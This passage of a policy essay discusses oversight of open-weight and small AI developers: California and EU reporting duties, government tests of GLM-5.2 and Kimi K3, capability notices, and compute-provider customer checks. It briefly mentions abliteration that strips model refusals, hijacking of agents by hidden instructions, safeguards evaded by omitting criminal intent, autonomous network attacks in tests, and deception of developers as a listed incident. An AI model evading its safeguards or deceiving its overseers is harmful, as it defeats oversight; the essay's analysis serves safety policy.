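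A more serious problem is that a small amount of compute can change a model a great deal. Appenzeller and Perault estimate that the final training run for DeepSeek's 70-billion-parameter version of Llama cost under $1,000, which at 2024 prices bought about 1.4 × 10^21 operations. The original Llama took about 6.3 × 10^24, assuming 15 trillion tokens of training data, so the limit would be 2.1 × 10^24. DeepSeek used less than a thousandth of the limit and made the model much better at mathematics.

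*Abliteration*, which finds and suppresses the internal activity associated with refusing a request, can remove a model's safeguards with even less compute. The Commission admits that few modifications now meet its criterion, which it describes as "primarily forward-looking".

A lower limit would require thousands of hobbyists to report, but the agency would learn little from them. It can already assume that somebody will remove the refusals from every popular open-weight model, so it doesn't need a form from each person who does. It would learn more by having the original developer or a government institute test a copy without refusals. Modifiers matter more when they add something the original model lacked, such as data on dangerous pathogens.

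### What changes when the weights are public

Requests to a closed model pass through the servers of the developer or a partner cloud company, so the developer can look for misuse, block a customer or withdraw the model. Once the developer publishes the weights, it can do this only for the copies it runs itself. The people most likely to cause harm can download the model and run it where the developer can't see them.

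| Duty | Does it work for an open-weight model? |
|---|---|
| Notice of a large training run | Yes |
| Test results at release | Yes, if the tests cover modified versions and the results come early enough |
| Safety framework | Up to release; later promises to monitor or withdraw the model have little effect |
| Summary of risks from internal use | Yes, for the developer's own use |
| Outside audit | Yes for testing and security before release, no for later use |
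| Whistleblower protection | Yes |
| Reporting stolen weights | Only before release |
| Reporting other incidents | Only those that someone tells the developer about |
| Monitoring use | Only on the developer's own servers |
| Correcting or withdrawing the model | No, except for copies that the developer runs |

Releasing a model's weights openly weakens incident reporting more than it weakens the other duties. California law defines four kinds of critical safety incident. One, unauthorised access to the weights, is impossible once the developer lets everyone download them. Another, deception of the developer, becomes unlikely because a copy on someone else's computer interacts with its user, and the definition doesn't cover deceiving users. The other two, catastrophic harm and a loss of control that injures someone, can still happen, but the developer doesn't break the law by failing to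 report an incident it never heard about. This is fair to the developer, but it means a low count of reported incidents from open-weight models would be weak evidence that they are safe.

The EU's duties for models with systemic risk depend even more on continued monitoring, because providers must assess the risks throughout a model's life. The AI Office told companies in July 2026 that this can include analysing how people use the model, according to Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle*. An open-weight developer can analyse use on its own service, read bug reports and watch public forums where people share modified versions. It should not have to estimate how many criminals use the model in private, because any number would be a guess.

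The duties that apply before release therefore matter more for open-weight models. A developer should test the model in the form an attacker would use, with its refusals removed and some extra training on the dangerous subject. OpenAI did this before it released the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. It trained a copy to be as good as possible at biology and hacking, and reported that even this copy fell short of the level at which its policy calls for stronger safeguards. Few small developers could afford to run the same test.

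The results also need to arrive earlier. California allows developers to publish on the day of release, which is tolerable for a closed model because the company can still withdraw it, but leaves no time to act on an open-weight model. Two to four weeks' notice would probably be enough for a preliminary government test. British and American testers published results for Moonshot's Kimi K3 one week after its first release, and the American team published a fuller report on Z.ai's GLM-5.2 after about three weeks.

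### Four kinds of developer

People who argue about "small developers" often have different companies in mind, and the best duties for one can be useless for another.

Some open-weight developers are large. OpenAI had billions of dollars in revenue when it released gpt-oss-120b. It said that training took 2.1 million hours on H100 chips, which comes to about 3 × 10^24 operations if the chips ran at 40% of their maximum speed. That is far below California's threshold. If a company like OpenAI released a similar model today, it would be a large frontier developer, but it would not owe a release report because the model would not be a frontier model. Companies of this size can easily afford to test their open-weight models, so it would be reasonable to extend the reporting duty to any open-weight model they release that is close to the best already available.

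Foreign laboratories near the frontier are harder to reach. Z.ai had revenue of $105 million in 2025, although investors valued it at about $65 billion the following July, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). Its revenue has doubled every year since 2022. If that continues, revenue will pass $500 million in 2028, and Z.ai could enter California's upper tier in 2029 if it has also trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. Until then, the law treats it as a small company at most. The EU's rules apply to anyone who puts a model on the European market, but an open-source developer below the systemic-risk threshold doesn't need a representative there, so officials may have nobody in the EU to ask. Governments will learn more about these models by testing them than by requiring reports.

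Modifiers are by far the largest group. DeepSeek, which modified Llama, is a well-documented example, but most modifiers are much smaller and adapt a model to a task such as answering customers' questions. They should owe only event-triggered duties.

Developers of almost any size can make important narrow models. In February 2025 the Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation in California, released Evo 2, a model trained on DNA instead of text. It can propose new sequences, and anyone can download its weights. The largest version has 40 billion parameters and was trained on about 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. The usual rule of thumb puts its training compute at 2.2 × 10^24 operations, which is 22 times the threshold for biological models in the 2023 executive order. No reporting law has replaced that threshold. Evo 2 is far below California's threshold of 10^26 operations, and it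 falls outside the EU's usual test because it doesn't generate language, images or video.

Arc left viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants out of the training data to make misuse harder, but other people can still try to add them back by fine-tuning. A good rule for biological models would therefore depend on what data a developer used as well as how much compute, since a compute threshold alone would miss a model as small as AlphaFold. Any developer knows, or can find out in a day, whether it deliberately trained a model on data from pathogens that infect people.

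### The case for light duties

Open-weight models let a start-up build a product without paying a large competitor for every request. They also let a university study how a model works internally, which it can't do through a closed company's website. If open release brought heavy reporting duties, some developers would keep their weights private or not release the model at all, which would benefit the largest closed companies most.

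Open weights also make outside scrutiny easier. Bommasani and colleagues recommend a "safe harbor" that legally protects outside evaluators who test a company's models. Evaluators need this protection less for an open-weight model, because they can download it and test it without an account that the company might cancel. Their findings can also replace part of a developer's report.

But if scrutiny after release reveals a danger, the developer can't recall weights that are already public. Suppose a model lets criminals do $1 million of damage a month. A closed developer that notices after two months can withdraw the model, limiting the total to $2 million. If the weights are public and the damage continues for two years, until defenders have caught up, the total is $24 million. On these invented figures, discovering the danger before release would prevent 12 times as much damage for the open-weight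 model. With only a few months' lead time, defenders may still be preparing when the weights appear.

In many cases, supporters of open release can reasonably argue that a new open-weight model adds little danger, however capable it is, because criminals can already download something similar. Digital Magazin reports that the EU's AI Office will accept clauses based on this "marginal risk" argument only in exceptional circumstances and with strict evidence.

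The answer also doesn't cover the first open-weight model to reach a new level of capability. That release deserves the most scrutiny, and later releases of similar ability deserve much less. This supports light duties for nearly all small developers, because their models trail the best open ones, but it is a poor argument for exempting a small laboratory whose model would become the most capable one available for anyone to download.

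### Government tests as a substitute

A government doesn't need the developer's help to test a published model. The American testing centre, CAISI, downloaded Z.ai's GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face and ran it on its own cloud servers. It repeated two of Z.ai's published tests to check that it had set up the model correctly, and got matching results. It then tested the model on mathematics, science, software and hacking, and compared it with closed American models.

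On ExploitBench, a model receives 41 real flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser and tries to turn each into a working attack. GLM-5.2 completed 21% of the possible steps. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 completed 38%, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 41% and Anthropic's Mythos Preview 57%. Overall, CAISI judged GLM-5.2 similar to GPT-5.2, which was about six months older.

Some of this information could not have come from Z.ai's own publications. Z.ai reported no results for hacking, safeguards or resistance to hijacking, in which hidden instructions in an email or document take over an AI agent. It also claimed that GLM-5.2 was roughly between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding ability, but CAISI found the model significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on a software test. CAISI had kept that test private, so Z.ai could not have trained the model on the answers.

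GLM-5.2's safeguards blocked most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, but none of ten tasks that asked the model to build an attack without stating a criminal purpose. The model also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did. CAISI measured how detailed these answers were but not whether they were correct, so the test gives little idea of how much the model would help someone make a weapon.

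The joint test of Kimi K3 came earlier in the model's life. Moonshot released the model on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on 23 July, four days before that date. Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. GLM-5.2's score was three points higher than in CAISI's report two weeks before, so small differences on this test mean little. Kimi K3 never managed to run arbitrary code on the target, while the strongest closed models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

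The testers also had Kimi K3 attack a simulated company network in 32 steps, a job that would take a human expert about 20 hours.

| Model | Average steps completed, out of 32 |
|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 11 |
| Kimi K3 | 17 |
| Most capable American models | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 completed the whole simulated attack in one of ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that it can attack small, weakly defended networks by itself if someone directs it to and gives it a way in. The simulation had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a real attack would be harder. Moonshot's hosting setup also limited the testers to a few evaluations. Even so, a hospital's security staff could learn more from the agencies' two-page assessment than from the release report that California requires of a small frontier developer.

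These tests now cover many of the leading Chinese models. CAISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, from November 2025, improved only modestly on DeepSeek's V3.1. It later found that DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed the American frontier by about eight months, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. Britain's AISI chose the open-weight models it tested because they were candidates to lead in hacking ability when they were released.

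That choice makes sense with a limited staff, but it leaves out narrow biological models and nearly all modified ones. CAISI also tested GLM-5.2 only with its built-in refusals in place and treats its results on misuse as a lower bound. Testing can't reveal how well a company protects an unreleased model, or what has already gone wrong, but it is by far the best source of information on a foreign laboratory that won't report. Governments should also test versions without refusals and, for biology, check whether the answers are right.

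### A notice for dangerous abilities

Government testers will not find a biology firm's toxin model unless the firm tells them about it. Under a capability-triggered notice rule, any developer, whatever its size or compute, would have to inform the agency once it has good evidence that its model has one of a few listed abilities. The evidence could be the developer's own test or a credible result from an outside researcher.

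The notice could fit on one page. It would cover the ability, the test, the base model, who has access and whether the developer plans to publish the weights. It should stay confidential, because criminals could learn from a public warning which downloadable model can design toxins. If the weights are not yet public, the notice should arrive at least two weeks before the developer releases them.

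As Ball and Ramakrishnan warn, developers may avoid tests that could bring them new duties. Suppose a test costs a company $20,000 and is worth $30,000 to it, because customers want the results. The company thinks there is a 5% chance of finding a dangerous ability.

| If a dangerous finding leads to | Cost of a finding | Expected cost | Net value of testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| No duty | $0 | $0 | $10,000 |
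| A one-page notice | $10,000 | $500 | $9,500 |
| Audits and a long delay | $400,000 | $20,000 | −$10,000 |

With these invented numbers, the company would still test if a finding led to a short notice, but not if it led to audits and a long delay. A notice should therefore trigger few other duties by itself. Legislators could also give prompt notices the protection suggested for near-miss reports, while penalising developers that find a danger and hide it. Some companies would still prefer not to know about dangers, particularly if they feared lawsuits or bad publicity.

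A company that trains a model on data about dangerous pathogens should have to run and pay for a basic test, because it has chosen an unusually risky subject. So should a large company that releases weights. When other small developers' models need a closer look, the state should pay. If that happened with 20 models a year at $100,000 each, the bill would be $2 million, far less than thousands of companies would spend on testing models with no plausible danger. The developer could send the weights to the government's testers or let them use the model on its own servers. Either way, a firm without biosecurity experts wouldn't have to judge its own results.

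The agency also needs to be able to act on the notice. California's office has no power under SB 53 to stop a release, so it could only test the model, warn the people who make synthetic DNA and ask the developer to wait. The European Commission can order a provider of a general-purpose model to reduce the model's risks or recall it, but this power would not cover most narrow biological models, and a recall would do little about copies that people had already downloaded. If the biology firm notified the agency before publishing its weights, a request to wait might achieve more than a recall order a month later.

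## Monitoring through cloud companies and model hosts

A small developer that never notifies an agency may still rent computers to train its model and publish the model on a website like Hugging Face. A few compute providers and model hosts therefore deal with thousands of developers between them. If the law required these companies to keep records and report certain customers, an agency could learn something about small developers without collecting a form from each one. The greenhouse programme similarly collects figures from fuel suppliers instead of from every boiler owner.

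Governments already make airlines check passengers' identities and banks report suspicious payments. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes a similar role for compute providers in AI. Providers would keep records of their large customers, check whether those customers' reports are plausible, and cut off customers that break the rules.

### What a compute provider can learn

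Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, adapt banks' identity checks. A provider bills by the chip-hour, so it can keep a running total of the operations each customer could have performed. When a customer approaches a set total, the provider asks for the customer's registration documents and the names of its directors and beneficial owners (the people who ultimately control it), then compares the answers with government registers. The customer also says what it wants the computers for and whether it is renting them to anyone else.

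After that, the provider watches for use that doesn't fit the customer's stated purpose. It records which customers it served or refused, and reports customers that match a profile the government has defined as high-risk, such as a company that can't explain where its money comes from.

| Information | Does the provider have it? | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Name, address, payment details | Yes, though customers can falsify them | Who is renting |
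| Number and type of chips, hours of use | Yes, and customers can hardly falsify them | The most compute the customer could have used |
| Power draw, traffic between machines | Usually | Whether the job looks like training |
| Activity inside each chip | Some providers do | A closer count of operations |
| The customer's code and data | No | What the model is for |

Providers can infer a fair amount from the middle rows. A large training run keeps thousands of chips busy at a steady rate for weeks, with heavy traffic between them and little to the outside world. Heim and colleagues cite classifiers trained on records from an MIT computing cluster that distinguished AI jobs across ten model designs with 95% accuracy. They warn that real customers' jobs would be harder to classify, because researchers ran most of the jobs in those records themselves, on a narrow range of hardware.

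Even a classifier that is right 95% of the time may not be accurate enough. Suppose a provider runs 2,000 large jobs a year, of which 20 are reportable training runs. The classifier would flag 19 of the 20, along with 99 other jobs, so about five in six flags would be wrong. The provider should therefore ask the customer about a flagged job before sending anything to the government.

Cloud providers cannot tell from a bill whether a customer is training on plant genes or on human viruses. Some newer chips have a protected mode that could let a customer prove a claim about its data without revealing the data, but nobody has fully tested this in commercial use. A rule that instead let providers read their customers' code would conflict with the promises they make to all their customers.

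### Which training runs stand out

At 40% of its maximum speed, an H100 chip performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, or roughly 10^21 a month. Dividing the total operations in a training run by 10^21 gives the number of H100s needed to finish it in a month.

| Training compute | Chips needed for a month | Chip-hours on the bill | Would the customer stand out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | 10 | 7,000 | No |
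| 10^23 | 100 | 70,000 | No |
| 10^24 | 1,000 | 700,000 | At a small provider |
| 10^25 | 10,000 | 7 million | Yes |
| 10^26 | 100,000 | 70 million | Yes, anywhere |

A longer run needs fewer chips. Heim and colleagues estimate that 10^26 operations would take about 60,000 H100s running for 90 days at 34% of their maximum speed. Their estimate looks high, because about 38,000 would be enough at 34% of the chip's usual 16-bit maximum. Very few customers rent either number of chips, and a provider would know who each of them is.

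Many ordinary customers rent 100 chips, including universities, start-ups and companies that run a chatbot for their own clients. A developer training a model with 10^23 operations, the threshold for Europe's basic documentation duties, would look much like these customers.

A running total can also mislead. A company that rents 800 chips for a year to answer its users' questions will pass 10^25 operations without training anything. The provider has to consider the rate and pattern of the customer's compute use as well as the total.

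Egan and Heim would start the checks at about the compute used to train GPT-4, which Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, puts at 2 × 10^25 operations. That is 20,000 chips running for a month. They reject a threshold low enough to cover every AI model because it would burden the industry and produce too much information to be useful. They are probably right, but with a high threshold, compute providers' checks can't replace the reports of thousands of small developers. Providers are well suited to finding a large developer that hasn't reported, such as a start-up with a frontier model and no sales, and to checking the figures of developers that have declared their compute.

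### The 2023 order and SB 1047

Executive Order 14110 contained one duty for the owners of large clusters and another for cloud companies. Owners had to report the location and total computing power of any cluster above 10^20 operations a second if its machines exchanged data at more than 100 gigabits a second. Reaching 10^20 operations a second takes about 100,000 H100s at full speed. Since 29,000 H100s can perform 10^26 operations in 100 days, a company could have trained a frontier model on a cluster too small to report, though it would still have had to report the model.

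The reporting duty for cloud providers covered only foreign customers, because it relied on an emergency-powers law that lets a president control dealings with foreigners. A provider had to tell the Commerce Department when a foreign customer used its computers to train a model with more than 10^26 operations. No provider checked what American developers reported about their own training runs.

In January 2024 Commerce proposed rules that went much further. American providers, and foreign companies reselling their services, would have had to verify the identity of every foreign customer, however little it rented. Critics doubted that this would stop hackers, and expected it to harm privacy and drive foreign customers to other providers. The rules would also have let the government require providers to restrict foreign accounts with a record of malicious hacking. But Heim and colleagues point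 out that officials would have had no explicit power to stop a foreign customer from training a model that somebody might misuse later. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

California's SB 1047 would have covered American customers too. Operators of large computing clusters would have had to identify any customer renting enough compute to train a model covered by the bill, ask about its purpose and assess whether it intended to train such a model. They would also have had to keep records for the attorney general and be able to shut down the customer's jobs. The governor vetoed the bill, so these duties never took effect. CSIS notes that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act impose duties only on developers.

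Requiring cloud companies to identify their customers, but not to be able to shut off their computing, would have met some of the critics' objections to the bill. Recording who rents 20,000 chips is far less intrusive than keeping the ability to switch them off, and the records would let California check whether a company has wrongly treated itself as exempt from the law.

### The live proposals in late 2026

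The US government has returned to customer checks, but its aim is to keep computing power from China rather than to learn about AI models. American rules stopped Chinese companies from buying the most advanced chips, but those companies could apparently rent time on the same chips in other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) recounts that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of these chips.

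In November 2026 the Commerce Department issued an interim rule to close this gap. A supplier now needs a licence to send chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the data centre will provide more than a set amount of computing power to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China or another listed country. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the rule also covers access through an intermediary and adds together the computing power of data centres that share work. Suppliers must keep records of how the data centre checks its customers. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) reports that data centres already providing such access have 90 days to get a licence.

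The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", the department's measure of chip speed. About 750 H100s reach it, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). By the arithmetic above, 750 chips could perform about 8 × 10^23 operations in a month and nearly 10^25 in a year. They could have trained a model the size of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 in seven or eight months. The rule therefore applies to training runs far smaller than the 10^26 operations in the state laws.

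But the rule depends on who the customer is, and licence applicants don't have to describe what a model can do. The rule also doesn't cover an American start-up that rents American chips.

Its legal basis is also uncertain. The department used to advise that providing computing capacity was not an export, because the provider ships nothing to the user. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the department had supported a bill to give it this power, apparently believing that it needed one. Wise's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) reports that the House passed that bill by 369 votes to 22 in January. The Senate has not yet voted on it.

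Legislation may be quicker. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that congressional leaders agreed in early December to attach three chip bills to the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for half a century. One of them, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would permanently ban remote access from China to the most advanced chips, according to Lau and colleagues. Comments on the interim rule close on 19 January 2027.

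An environmental bill might incidentally give governments more information about training. The bill, described in Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026), would require AI data centres above 50 megawatts to report to the EPA every year, mostly in public. If each H100 chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, 50 megawatts would power about 36,000 of them. Those could perform 10^26 operations in 80 days, so the reports would cover most of the sites where anyone could train a frontier model.

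### What a model host could record

Unlike a compute provider, a model host has the model itself. It can count the parameters, run tests, and see which account uploaded the files and when. Hugging Face already shows much of this on each model's page, along with the licence, the number of recent downloads and the base model, if the uploader has named one. A record-keeping duty could make naming the base model compulsory and require the host to keep the record after an uploader deletes the files.

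Some uploaders would fail to name the base model or would name the wrong one. The host could catch many of them by comparing weights, because a fine-tuned model's weights usually stay close to the original's. Distillation is harder to detect, since the new model need not share any of the old one's weights.

These records would be most useful when someone finds a danger in a popular base model. Its developer may not know who has built on it, but the host could list the known derivatives and write to everyone who uploaded one. A government institute could also use the list to decide which modified models to test, which is a gap in its present work.

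The host would need a way to narrow the list of models to review. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people upload 1,000 models a day and that an initial review of each takes 15 minutes. Reviewing them all would take 250 hours a day. If the host reviewed only models trained on biological sequences and those built on the ten most capable open-weight models, perhaps 20 would remain, and one person could review them in five hours.

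The law should require hosts only to keep the records, answer an agency's questions about a particular model and pass on warnings. It should not require them to decide which models are dangerous, because few of them employ biologists, and a host that faced a fine for every mistake would probably remove hundreds of harmless models.

A model host's records show what developers publish there, but very little about how people use it. Downloads are a poor measure of use, because a company might download a model once and serve a million people with it, while an automated testing system might fetch the same files every night. After a download, the host knows no more than the developer does about what happens to the copy. The records also omit models that developers publish on their own websites or on a foreign host, and the many models that never leave the company that made them.

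### Objections to using intermediaries

Privacy is a serious objection, even if providers never look at code or data. A competitor could use a list of who is renting 10,000 chips to work out when to expect a new model. Foreign customers may also fear that the American government will use the scheme to spy on them. Heim and colleagues mention that in 2022 the government ordered Microsoft to give it access to at least 42,000 accounts under a surveillance law, and that Europe's top court has twice struck down arrangements for sending Europeans' data to the United States. They suggest that, for customers in allied countries, providers could report to the customer's own government instead.

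A high threshold keeps this problem small. At 10^25 operations the checks would affect a few dozen companies, most of them already well known, but at 10^23 they would affect a great many customers who are not training anything. Broad checks can become expensive, as they have in banking. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that American financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on financial-crime compliance in 2022. Banks largely ignored their reporting duties until 1985, when a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston led to a sharp rise in reports. A scheme for compute providers would therefore need penalties from the start.

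Some developers own their data centres, and others have close financial ties to their provider, as OpenAI has had with Microsoft. In both cases the provider has a reason to overlook a missing report. Belfield proposes that auditors receive anonymised reports on how the largest data centres use their chips, and that inspections follow later. This conflict of interest matters less for small developers, since few of them own much hardware. A hundred chips would cost between $2.4 million and $4.8 million at Epoch AI's prices, which a well-funded start-up could afford but a hobbyist could not.

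A customer who dislikes the checks could go to a provider in another country. The United States has some influence there because foreign data centres want American chips, and its new rule relies on that demand. Nvidia also refuses to sell to buyers that rent more than half of their chips to Chinese companies, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule*. But this influence will weaken as other countries make better chips. Banking again offers a model in the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that sets common standards for identity checks and names the countries that fail to apply them. A similar body for compute would take years to build because governments disagree far more about the risks of AI than about money laundering.

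Customers can also avoid being reported by dividing their work between providers, much as people once split bank deposits to stay below the $10,000 reporting limit. Heim and colleagues reply that a new generation of models usually needs about ten times as much compute as the last. If the threshold is slightly above today's models, a developer would need more than ten providers to hide a next-generation training run, and few providers have that much capacity. This argument is convincing for a run of 10^26 operations, because even a tenth of it takes 10,000 chips for a month, but not for smaller runs, whose parts would look like ordinary jobs. An agency could add up the totals each provider reports, which would also avoid the antitrust problems that providers might face if they shared customer lists.

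None of these replies addresses abilities that take little compute to create. The last stage of training for DeepSeek's version of Llama comes to less than 1,000 chip-hours at the speed assumed above. A biology firm that used 10^22 operations to fine-tune a model on toxins would have rented ten chips for a month. Egan and Heim accept that their scheme would miss specialised models like these and leave them to other safeguards. Compute used to run a model can produce a large bill, but the provider can't easily tell whether it comes from a thousand agents working on one attack or a thousand customers asking for recipes.

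Compute providers can still help trace incidents to small developers. When a victim of a break-in finds an unfamiliar network address in its logs, the provider that owns the address can look up which customer was using it and for how long. If the July attack on Hugging Face had come from a ten-person company's agents on rented machines, this might have been the fastest way to identify the company. Providers already keep the necessary records for billing. The law would only have to set how long they must keep them and when an agency may request them.
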